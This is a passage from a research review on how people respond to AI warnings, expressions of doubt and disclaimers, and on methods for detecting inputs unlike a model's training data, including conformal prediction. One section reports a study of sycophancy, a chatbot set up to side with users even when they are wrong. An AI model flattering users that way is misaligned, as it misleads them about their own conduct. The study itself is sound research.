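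Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, measured how people responded to events in a simulated flight task. When a mostly reliable automated aid failed to point out an event, people who had the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people who had no aid and had to watch the gauges themselves.

Telling people about automation bias helps less than one might hope. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues trained some participants to recognize it. The training made them less likely to follow a wrong instruction from the aid, but no better at noticing events the aid had missed. Working in pairs did not help either. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had more success by letting people experience the automation's failures during training. Those people checked it more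 thoroughly afterwards, although some still followed wrong advice.

Two recent studies also suggest that training offers limited protection. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,000 hospital employees over eight months. Training lowered the rate at which employees fell for them by less than two percentage points. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors then diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Those who received correct advice scored 84.9%, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%. All the doctors had the training, so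 the study can't show how much it helped, but it didn't protect them completely.

Warnings such as "stay alert" and "check important information" require constant vigilance, which people can't sustain. A warning about a specific operating limit requires much less. If the errors in patient summaries occur only in records with handwritten notes, and these make up 20 of every 200, the doctor can check those 20 in 40 minutes and find the same error that checking all 200 would reveal. To give such a warning, the developer has to know where the errors occur, which is another reason to test each condition separately.

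### Do product warnings prevent accidents?

Some researchers doubt that product warnings do much good. McCarthy, Finnegan and colleagues (1984), in *Product Information Presentation, User Behavior, and Safety*, reviewed the literature and found no good evidence that such warnings had a measurable effect on safety. Purswell, Krenek and Dorris (1987), in *Warning Effectiveness*, observed that few studies had examined whether warnings work, while many dealt with the need for warnings or with presumed rules for writing them.

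Occupational Health & Safety's *Why Warnings Fail* (2004) gives the sceptics' explanation, arguing that users learn from experience that warnings are frequent and accidents are rare. Immediate and certain consequences influence people more than delayed and uncertain ones, which is probably why an "Out of Order" sign works so well. Anyone who ignores it finds out at once that the machine is broken. A family that ignores the skin-spot app's warning will usually suffer no harm, because most spots are benign, and each uneventful use makes the warning less convincing.

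Visual Expert, a website on human factors, adds that experiments overstate the effect of warnings. People in a study know that someone is watching and think more deliberately than usual, and complying takes little effort. At home, people are pursuing some other goal and rarely think about safety.

The browser studies measured how people behaved in their ordinary lives, where they heeded the Firefox SSL warning more often than people had in the laboratory, even though heeding it meant giving up the page they wanted. But a browser warning fills the screen and stops the user at the moment of danger. A label on a bottle does neither, so we can infer little about labels from the success of browser warnings.

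None of these studies counted accidents. Felt and colleagues could not tell which of their warnings concerned real attacks, and the students who rejected risky apps were never in danger. The sceptics seem right about general warnings on familiar products, where people have often ignored the message without harm. But they are wrong if they mean that no warning can change behaviour. AI developers can choose which kind of warning to use, because software can interrupt people in a way that a printed label can't.

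### How much each feature helps

The measured effects vary greatly:

| Change | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Safety information moved into the directions | Readers rose from 48% to 82% | The University Record |
| A specific action ("open a window") | Compliance more than doubled | The University Record |
| Directions as a numbered list | No significant effect | The University Record |
| Simpler, more specific browser text | Adherence rose from 30.9% to 32.1% | Felt and colleagues |
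| Prominent safe choice and hidden unsafe one | Adherence rose from 32.1% to 58.3% | Felt and colleagues |
| Yellow background instead of grey | Adherence fell from 58.3% to 53.3% | Felt and colleagues |
| Changing appearance | 76% adherence after three weeks, against 55% | Vance and colleagues |
| Drug alerts sorted by severity | Acceptance of moderately severe alerts was 29%, against 10% | Paterno and colleagues |

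The rows in the table measure different things in different people, so they don't form a ranking. The table leaves out the inconvenience of complying because the accounts of the door and goggles studies give no percentages. Inconvenience may matter more than anything in the table, though, since the signs in those studies had almost no effect when complying was inconvenient.

Wording more than doubled compliance in one study and barely changed it in another. This is probably because "open a window" told people something they could do, while Chrome's users already knew they could leave the page. Clearer text helps most when people don't know what to do. Wogalter and colleagues recommend lists over paragraphs and report that colour attracts attention, yet the numbered list made no difference and the yellow background did worse. Developers can't assume that a design will work because it follows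 the guidelines.

### Where a legally sufficient text would fail

A warning can be accurate, clear and specific about the harm, as the unread Autopilot manual appeared to be, and still fail because users don't pay attention to it. Courts and lawyers study the wording closely, but a user may see it for only 1.5 seconds, for the fiftieth time, while trying to do something else.

The skin-spot app's full warning would do well under the Florida test. But frequent users would soon stop noticing it if the developer printed it in small type under every result, and hardly anyone would open it if it were behind a link. Even a parent who read it might put off the appointment, because it is expensive and the app has been right before.

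A bright button marked "Book a doctor's appointment" might send more parents to a doctor than any written paragraph, but it states no danger, so a court could treat it as an instruction rather than a warning. The developer needs a paragraph stating the danger, both for the court and for parents who want a reason, and the button for everyone else.

The developer should also test the two together on people who resemble its users. Wogalter and colleagues note that very few warnings in use have had any such test. The developer could show some parents a "no concern" result with the warning and others the same result without it, then count how many in each group arrange to see a doctor. If the numbers are the same, the warning has failed, even if it is well written.

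## How users respond to disclaimers and expressions of doubt from AI

Most of a chatbot's answers are worth using, so a warning has to keep people from relying on the wrong ones without discouraging them from using the rest. Several experiments have tested whether disclaimers and expressions of doubt can do this.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

In an early experiment, *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of expressing doubt. They gave eight yes-or-no medical questions to 404 workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants could search the web, and most also saw answers from an AI search engine, which was wrong on four of the eight questions. One group saw only plain answers. In two others, half the answers opened with doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") or impersonally ("It's not clear,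 but it seems like"). The researchers added the doubt at random, so it didn't indicate which answers were wrong.

When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its plain answers got 33% of questions right, compared with 65% for people who had no AI. Overall accuracy was 64% with plain answers, 68% with impersonal doubt and 73% with first-person doubt, and only the first-person improvement was statistically significant. People without AI scored 74%, so first-person doubt roughly made up for the damage but did not make the AI useful, though a more accurate AI might have been.

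First-person doubt may lower trust in the whole system, while impersonal doubt may affect mainly the answer that contains it. People in the first-person group were warier even of answers that expressed no doubt. When such an answer was wrong, they got the question right 44% of the time, against 33% in both the impersonal group and the group that saw only plain answers. They were also more likely to blame the doubt on the system's limitations, while the impersonal group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. Kim and colleagues did not set out to test this difference, so it needs another experiment.

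Microsoft now includes first-person doubt in its guidance for designers, but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises teams to test them with users. Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, so each phrase probably had only about 25 responses, but the gap between the first phrase and the last is too large to be due to chance.

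### Why lower trust is not enough

Over-reliance is accepting a wrong answer from an AI system, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both.

Suppose a chatbot answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a user who would get half of them right alone accepts every answer, scoring 90. A warning then makes the user reject one answer in five, whether it is right or wrong. The user rejects 18 right answers and 2 wrong ones, gets half of those 20 questions right alone, and ends up with 82. The warning has reduced both trust and over-reliance, but the user is worse off. If the warning had instead led the user to reject 8 wrong answers and 2 right ones, the score would have risen to 93.

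Laboratory studies can hide this harm because they usually make half the AI's answers wrong. With such a chatbot, the same user would answer 50 questions correctly both before and after the warning.

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) found this kind of general distrust among 36 Estonian school students. Some read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well, while the others read only a general introduction. All the students then saw ChatGPT's answers to eight maths puzzles, and half the answers were wrong. The students who had read about the limitations accepted slightly fewer wrong answers, a difference that could easily be chance, but rejected almost twice as many right ones. With so few students, the size of the effect is uncertain. Longer teaching may do better, since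 *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy programme improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task.

Telling people to be sceptical of an AI's advice has also failed. Peters and Scharlau asked people to classify images with advice from an AI that became less reliable during the experiment. Calls for scepticism did not improve participants' performance and tended to make it worse, according to TRR 318, a research group at Paderborn University.

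Under-reliance happens outside the laboratory too. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed students' conversations with ChatGPT about quiz problems. In 14.6% of cases the student ignored a correct suggestion and then answered wrongly, while in about 4.5% the student followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer. These figures don't show which tendency was stronger, because ChatGPT may have given more correct suggestions than incorrect ones. To compare the two, researchers need the share of correct suggestions that people reject and the share of incorrect suggestions that they accept.

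General distrust does less harm when people have something better to rely on. A family that distrusts every "no concern" result and sees a doctor each time loses time and money, but it won't miss a melanoma because of the app. The user in the example became less accurate because their only alternative was to guess.

### What models know and what users think they know

A warning about a particular answer could avoid general distrust if the system had some idea of when it was likely to be wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read those answers. The 301 participants, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, read explanations from three older models and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

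The researchers used the AUC, the same measure used for the sepsis model, to test how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models' confidence scored about 0.75 to 0.78, and the participants' about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information that their ordinary explanations did not convey.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at judging whether an answer was correct. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the style of explanation from question to question. Participants saw either a single sentence, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", or that sentence with an explanation, which for one model was typically 115 words long. Participants were more confident when they saw the long explanations, but the AUC was 0.54, against 0.57 for the sentence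 alone. A developer that adds detail to help users check an answer may instead make them more confident in it.

Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" appeared when the model's confidence was low. Participants judged the accuracy of these answers better. But they did no better at answering the multiple-choice questions themselves, because most of them lacked the specialist knowledge. Across these experiments, when participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. An expression of doubt is more useful if it comes with a source to check or a person to ask.

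### A sentence, a number or highlighted words

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested three ways developers can put doubt into an AI's answers on 400 people recruited through Prolific. Each person answered two logic problems from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and could change their answers. Half the advice on the logic problems was wrong.

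One group's advice ended with a sentence that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". Another saw red or pink highlighting on words the model had assigned a low probability. A third saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it.

Bo and colleagues counted only cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice, because agreement might otherwise be a coincidence. They then calculated a ratio:

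appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed ÷ share of bad advice followed

A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often. On the logic problems, people who saw plain advice followed 66% of the good advice and 56% of the bad, a ratio of about 1.2. Those who also saw the added sentence followed 71% and 44%, a ratio of 1.6. This was the only statistically significant improvement in the ratio, and the sentence did not significantly improve it on the bean jars. The ratio can also mislead by itself, because someone who follows 10% of good advice and 5% of bad advice gets a ratio of 2 while ignoring 90% of the good advice.

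On the logic problems, the added sentence changed which advice people followed without significantly lowering their ratings of its accuracy. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, cites this experiment as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, but the logic results don't fit that reading.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three ways of showing a language model's uncertainty. They gave 192 people recruited on Prolific eight difficult medical questions with answers from a language model, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. A second saw one percentage for the whole answer, a third saw a percentage for each step in a diagram of the reasoning, and a fourth saw uncertain words highlighted. Participants could open links or search the web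 from the same screen.

None of the displays improved accuracy, which was 66% without them and 62% to 65% with them. The diagram was meant to prompt checking, but it made people check less. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% with no display, and searched the web less often. People apparently used the diagram as a substitute for checking. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool seemed to summarise all the key information.

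The model generated the percentages, and the researchers did not select answers for which the percentages were accurate. More accurate percentages might have helped, so the result is evidence only against the numerical displays that developers can easily build today.

Highlighting had opposite effects in the two experiments. Bo and colleagues' participants followed highlighted advice less often, whether it was good or bad, while Villavicencio and colleagues' participants agreed with it more often. The highlights mark words that the model was unlikely to choose, which aren't necessarily the words that are likely to be wrong. A model may split its probability between "big" and "large" and then give a high probability to a wrong dose. Readers may also assume that unhighlighted words have been verified. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports that labelling AI-generated images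 had a similar effect, making people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with unlabelled images.

These are the two error rates in the experiments that allow a comparison:

| Form of doubt | Wrong answers accepted, without and with it | Right answers rejected, without and with it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person doubt | 56%, 48% | 8%, 11% | Kim and colleagues |
| Impersonal doubt | 67%, 52% | 5%, 17% | Kim and colleagues |
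| Sentence asking users to verify (logic problems) | 56%, 44% | 34%, 29% | Bo and colleagues |
| Highlighted words (logic problems) | 56%, 38% | 34%, 48% | Bo and colleagues |
| Highlighted words (medical questions) | 52%, 57% | 17%, 11% | Villavicencio and colleagues |
| One percentage for the answer | 52%, 55% | 17%, 23% | Villavicencio and colleagues |
| Text about limitations, read beforehand | 56%, 49% | 19%, 37% | Puppart and Aru |

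Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the tasks differ too much to support a ranking. Still, only the sentence asking users to verify reduced both types of error, while the single percentage slightly increased both. Nearly everything else reduced one type and increased the other.

### A standing notice above or below the chat

A notice that stays on the screen is the cheapest option, but the evidence for it is the weakest. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested one on 2,610 people recruited through Prolific. Each participant discussed a real conflict in their life with a chatbot instructed to take the participant's side. The researchers gave this instruction to imitate sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users even when the users are wrong.

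One group saw no notice, and a second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human" above the conversation. A third saw a notice that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A fourth saw the same notice and a statement that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

The plain statement that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. California's SB 243 requires a similar statement from companion chatbots, though for a different purpose. The two longer notices made people trust the chatbot less and rate it as less objective. But people who saw them were about as convinced they had been in the right, and about as unwilling to apologise or make amends, as people who saw no notice.

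The contrast between trust and influence is less sharp than the title suggests. The longer notices lowered trust ratings by only 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and people's belief that they were in the right fell by 0.08 or 0.09, which could be due to chance. The data are also consistent with a real drop of up to about 0.2 in that belief, but even that would leave most of the chatbot's influence in place.

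The longest notice named both a failure and a harm, which many warnings omit, but it did not tell people what to do. It might have worked better if it had suggested asking the chatbot for the other person's side of the story. Ibrahim and colleagues offer other explanations: the notices did not change how well people felt the chatbot understood them, and people may accept that flattery works on others but doubt that it works on them.

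Users say they want notices that suggest an action. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports a survey in which respondents rated phrases such as "AI can make mistakes" poorly and preferred ones such as "double-check for accuracy". Most already knew that AI makes mistakes. However, the survey measured preferences, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that people's opinions about a chatbot can change without much change in their behavior.

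### The decline in medical disclaimers

Newer chatbots include fewer disclaimers in their answers to medical questions. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released between 2022 and 2025 the same 500 medical questions that patients commonly search for, three times each. The share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for the 2024 models and 0.97% for the 2025 models.

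The baseline average comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose disclaimer rate varied widely by topic. It included a disclaimer in 81% of answers about mental health but only 0.3% of answers about medicines and drug interactions. The rate for medicines, where a wrong answer can quickly cause harm, was therefore already too low to fall much further.

Sharma and colleagues also tested medical images and report that disclaimers fell from 19.6% of answers in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 average seems too low, because in their own results one of the four 2025 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, included disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type. The other three included almost none, so the decline is real for them.

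The study counted only statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, and excluded advice such as "I suggest you consult your physician". An answer without a disclaimer could therefore still have advised the patient to see a doctor, which may be more useful than a disclaimer. The researchers also used the models through the interface for programmers, which leaves out any notice that an app displays around the answer. They finished testing in April 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

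Winters, the pastor who alleges that ChatGPT's disclaimers diminished over more than a year of health advice, may have seen fewer of them because OpenAI updated the model, rather than because his conversations grew longer. In these results, the disclaimer rate for mammograms from GPT-4o, the model he used, fell from 11.7% in the May 2024 version to 1.7% in August and zero in November. The mammogram task differs from the questions he asked, so this is only a possibility.

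Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the question is. The experiments give more support for adapting the disclaimer than for including it every time. A fixed statement that the chatbot is not a doctor can't help a patient tell right answers from wrong ones. Removing it may have done less harm than the fall in disclaimers from 26% to 1% suggests, but developers do not seem to have replaced it with anything more specific.

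### Paid participants and low stakes

Kim, Steyvers, Bo, Villavicencio, Ibrahim and their colleagues all recruited people who take online studies for pay. In the experiment with the logic problems and bean jars, participants earned $1.28 and an average bonus of seven cents for correct answers. In the other studies, the answers to the medical questions didn't affect anyone's health. People might check more carefully when the symptoms are their own, or they might accept a reassuring answer because they want it to be true.

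Higher pay would probably not change the results much. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment that deliberately used a model that usually got the questions wrong. Paying people for accuracy raised their score from 9% to 16%, still below the 27% that people scored without AI. But a small payment doesn't motivate people the way the fear of having cancer does. Ibrahim and colleagues came closest to testing people with a real stake, because their participants discussed their own relationships, and the notices had little effect in that study.

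The high error rate may matter more. People check a system's answers less when it is usually right, so experiments in which half the answers are wrong may overstate how carefully people use a real chatbot.

The sessions were also too short for habituation. Bo and colleagues' participants saw the verification request four times, and it helped on two of those occasions. A regular chatbot user would see it thousands of times.

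## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

A system can check each input before anyone uses the output, rather than show the same notice with every answer. If the input looks unlike the training data, the system can give a warning or withhold the result.

Most detectors compute a number for each input and flag the input if that number crosses a threshold. Researchers compare detectors by their AUC, which here is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one.

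### Confidence and energy

The simplest detector uses the percentages that a classifier already produces. If f_k(x) is the classifier's score for answer k on input x, the softmax function turns it into a probability:

p_k(x) = e^{f_k(x)} / Σ_i e^{f_i(x)}

One detector takes the largest probability a classifier assigns to any class, called the maximum softmax probability, and flags the input if it is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, made this method the starting point for later work. They found that this probability is misleading by itself but useful for comparing inputs. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, but it usually gave real digits even higher confidence, so the detector still distinguished digits from noise with an AUC of 0.90.

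Suppose the skin-spot app scores two photographs as follows:

| Photograph | Score for "no concern" | Score for "see a doctor" | Confidence in "no concern" | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless mole | 9.6 | 5.0 | 99% | −9.61 |
| Plain carpet | 5.6 | 1.0 | 99% | −5.61 |

The carpet has no irregular edge, so "no concern" scores 4.6 points higher, and softmax gives it a probability of 1/(1 + e^{−4.6}), or 99%. Both scores are low because the carpet has few of the features of skin, but softmax uses only the difference between them.

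The energy score keeps the information that softmax discards. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

E(x) = −T log Σ_i e^{f_i(x)/T}

where T is a constant, set to 1 in the table. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy, so a detector that flagged anything above −7 would stop the carpet and accept the mole. The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the energy plus the highest score. For both photographs that sum is −0.01, which is why their percentages are the same.

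In an example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier of animals and vehicles was 99% confident about a picture of a house number and almost 100% confident about a familiar image, but the two images' energies were further apart, at −7.11 and −11.19. They also tested six sets of unfamiliar images, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted fell from 51% with softmax to 33% with energy. The average AUC rose only from 0.91 to 0.92, so the benefit of using energy depends heavily on the threshold. Energy can also fail on the extreme inputs that Hein and colleagues studied, if the highest score keeps rising along with the gap.

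### Distance and disagreement

Other detectors look inside the network. Just before it scores the answers, a classifier represents a photograph as a list of numbers called features, and photographs of the same kind tend to have similar features. A common measure of how far a new photograph lies from the training data is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

d(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

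Here z is the photograph's features, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ is a matrix that records how the features vary together. If they vary independently, the formula divides each difference between z and μ_c by that feature's standard deviation and squares the result. A difference of 5 therefore adds 25 to the distance if the standard deviation is 1, but only 0.25 if it is 10.

The Mahalanobis method works best when all classes form clouds of roughly the same oval shape, which they often don't. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) describes two alternatives. A nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance to the closest training examples and assumes nothing about shape, but it has to store the training examples' features. The paper's own method stores only the lowest and highest value of each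 feature in each cluster of training images, then counts how many of a new image's values fall outside those ranges.

A developer can also train several models separately and see whether they disagree. Entropy, H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k, measures how unsure a prediction is, from 0 for certainty to 1 for an even split between two answers. The measure of disagreement is

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

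Suppose one model gives "no concern" a 99% probability and another gives "see a doctor" a 99% probability. Their average is an even split, which has an entropy of 1. Each model's own entropy is only 0.08, so the disagreement is 0.92. If both models were split evenly, the disagreement would be zero, because both would rate the spot as equally ambiguous.

More training data can make disagreement between models a weaker sign that an input is unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that models trained on more of the same kind of data increasingly agree with one another, even about inputs that none of them has seen. When the researchers approximated a range of plausible models for classifying aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as the training set grew.

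### Unfamiliar inputs that look familiar

Researchers call an input far if it is easy to tell from the training data, as a carpet is from skin, and near if it looks much like that data, as a child's mole can look like an adult's. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods on both kinds of input and found that none was best on every dataset. The table gives AUCs for a network trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The figures for SCALE, which adjusts the network's internal activity before scoring an image, come from the later comparison by Yahiaoui and colleagues.

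| Method | Far images | Near images |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Energy | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| SCALE | 0.97 | 0.81 |

The energy detector outperforms the softmax detector on the far images but not on the near ones. The near figures are worse in practice than they may look. Yahiaoui and colleagues report that, on this benchmark, a softmax detector that catches 95% of near images also flags 66% of familiar ones. If children's photographs were equally hard to detect, the skin-spot app would have to turn away about two-thirds of adults to catch nearly all the children.

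Part of the drop comes from how Zhang and colleagues built the test. With 1,000 categories, it was hard to say which other images counted as similar, so they sorted the sets by how hard detection was. On a smaller dataset, CIFAR-10, they sorted by content, and the AUC for softmax fell only from 0.91 to 0.88. On another, CIFAR-100, softmax did slightly better on near images than on far ones. Near inputs are usually harder, but a developer can't assume the drop will be as large as in the table.

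Newer methods still have more trouble detecting inputs near the training data than distant ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses a model that handles images and text, and reports an AUC of 0.97 on pictures of textures but 0.84 on a near set. *DUO* (2026) uses diffusion models, a type of image generator, and averages 0.835 on near pairs of small-image datasets. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that some detectors struggle even with extremely distant inputs, which people often assume are the easiest. It also notes that researchers developed most detectors on everyday photographs, so the developer of a medical app should repeat the tests on medical images.

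Tests of these detectors are easy to get wrong. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a detector for unfamiliar documents that had an AUC of 0.326, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The testers had labelled one kind of document "unfamiliar" although it was in the training data. After they removed it from the training data, the AUC for that kind of document was 0.911.

### When detection cannot be learned

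Benchmarks can't show whether a better method would solve the problem. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied this question mathematically in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They assume a detector learns only from familiar data, because nobody can collect every kind of unfamiliar input. They call detection learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest that its family of rules allows as the training data grows. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

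If a share α of the inputs in use are unfamiliar, a rule h has the error

R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

where R_in is its error rate on familiar inputs and R_out is the share of unfamiliar inputs that it misses.

Detection can fail when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. As an extreme case, suppose the skin-spot app receives close-ups in which adult and child skin look identical. If 10% of the close-ups show children, accepting them all gives an error of 10% and rejecting them all gives an error of 90%, so the best rule is to accept them all. If 90% show children, the two error rates swap and the best rule is to reject them all. The training photographs show only adults in both situations, so the algorithm can't learn from them which rule to use, no matter how many are collected.

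The general proof uses the same reasoning. As α changes, the error of any fixed rule follows a straight line, but the lowest possible error in this example, the smaller of α and 1 − α, rises and then falls. Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs when α is unknown and the lowest possible error doesn't follow a straight line.

Detection can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap. Any training set leaves gaps between its examples, and it is impossible to tell from the data whether a gap contains unfamiliar photographs or familiar ones that nobody has collected yet. Fang and colleagues prove that if the unfamiliar data could be anything that doesn't overlap with the familiar data, standard neural networks, including those with softmax or energy scores, can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs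 meet this condition, but even at 100 by 100 pixels there are 256^10,000 possible grey images, a number with about 24,000 digits.

The results are better when unfamiliar inputs always lie at least a fixed distance from familiar ones. Under some further conditions, the nearest-neighbour method then succeeds given enough data. In a longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang and colleagues extend the theory to AUC and again conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

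Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider this theory too pessimistic, since detectors work reasonably well in practice. Fang and colleagues call detection learnable only if one amount of training data is enough for every case. When Garov and Chaudhuri let the amount depend on the case, several negative results become positive. For example, detection becomes learnable when the familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap and the density of one of them varies smoothly. But they prove that a lack of overlap is not enough by itself, even under their looser definition. A developer relying on their positive results might also have no way to know in advance how many photographs it needs.

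### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs can flag inputs that the system handles correctly and miss ones that it gets wrong. If the developer had trained the skin-spot app only on clinic photographs, a perfect detector would flag all 50 phone photographs of adult melanomas in the app's tests, including the 39 that the app got right, but none of the 12 melanomas that the app missed in adults' clinic photographs.

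Li and colleagues argue that the common methods don't really measure unfamiliarity either. Softmax methods measure whether the model is unsure which of its known answers fits, and distance methods measure whether the input's features are unusual. An input can come from a source the model wasn't trained on without triggering either method.

In one experiment, a network learned to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy. When it was then shown dogs, the Mahalanobis method had an AUC of only 0.54 for detecting them as unfamiliar. The network had never needed to learn how dogs differ from cats, so it gave them nearly the same features. An app that learns only to separate melanomas from harmless spots may likewise never learn how a child's skin differs from an adult's.

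A model can also be uncertain about familiar inputs, because some of them are ambiguous. When Li and colleagues tested whether uncertainty-based methods could distinguish unfamiliar images from ordinary photographs containing several objects, the methods had an AUC of only about 0.6. In a test of 14 image models, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

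The reported result for text is even worse. A model that judged whether one sentence follows from another was 96% accurate on familiar examples, but its detector failed to flag more than 90% of the examples from two other datasets. However, one of those datasets uses the same task with different sentences, so the model may have answered many of its examples correctly. Flagging those would have improved the detector's score but withheld correct answers from users.

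Training a model to be unsure about unfamiliar examples has a similar drawback. Li and colleagues found that it improved detection on most benchmarks but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects shown in a different style or under different conditions. Training the skin-spot app this way might make it worse on phone photographs. For mild changes, such as noisy images or a different hospital, Li and colleagues recommend that developers usually try to make the model work rather than flag the input.

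Their objection has less force when a developer uses softmax to predict errors, because users care whether an answer is wrong, not where the input came from. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested this use separately and found that, on familiar images, the maximum softmax probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100. This score still can't catch confident mistakes like the one in the carpet example. The developer of the skin-spot app should therefore test a detector on both phone and clinic photographs, and judge it by how many wrong results it stops and how many right ones it withholds.

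### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a guarantee about errors. It returns a set of possible answers and controls how often that set leaves out the right one. For the skin-spot app, the developer would proceed as follows:

1. Set aside 99 labelled photographs that played no part in training.
2. For each one, calculate 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A confident mistake scores close to 1.
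3. Choose an acceptable error rate ε, such as 10%. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the cut-off. With n photographs, its position is (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
4. For a new photograph, keep every answer for which 1 − p is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.7. If the model gives "no concern" 80% and "see a doctor" 20%, their scores are 0.2 and 0.8, so the app keeps only "no concern". If the split is 60% to 40%, it keeps both answers and can tell the user it cannot decide.

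The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the right answer. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, though a bad model will often return both answers.

The 10% error rate is no longer guaranteed if new photographs differ from the 99 used to set the cut-off. Suppose those 99 came from clinics, and 30% of phone photographs score above the cut-off. The set will then leave out the right answer for 30% of phone photographs instead of 10%, and the app will give no sign of this. If the model assigns a photograph of a carpet a 99% probability of "no concern", the app will still give that as its only answer. The developer could repeat the steps with phone photographs,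 but a phone update might break the guarantee again.

The guarantee also holds only on average. If one photograph in 200 shows a melanoma, the app could leave out "see a doctor" for every melanoma and still be right more than 90% of the time. Setting a separate cut-off for melanomas solves this, but that requires photographs of melanomas, and the developer has no phone photographs of melanomas in children.

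The same ranking method can set the threshold for a detector of unfamiliar photographs. It can guarantee that the detector flags no more than 5% of familiar photographs on average, but it can't guarantee that the detector catches any particular share of unfamiliar ones.

### Large language models

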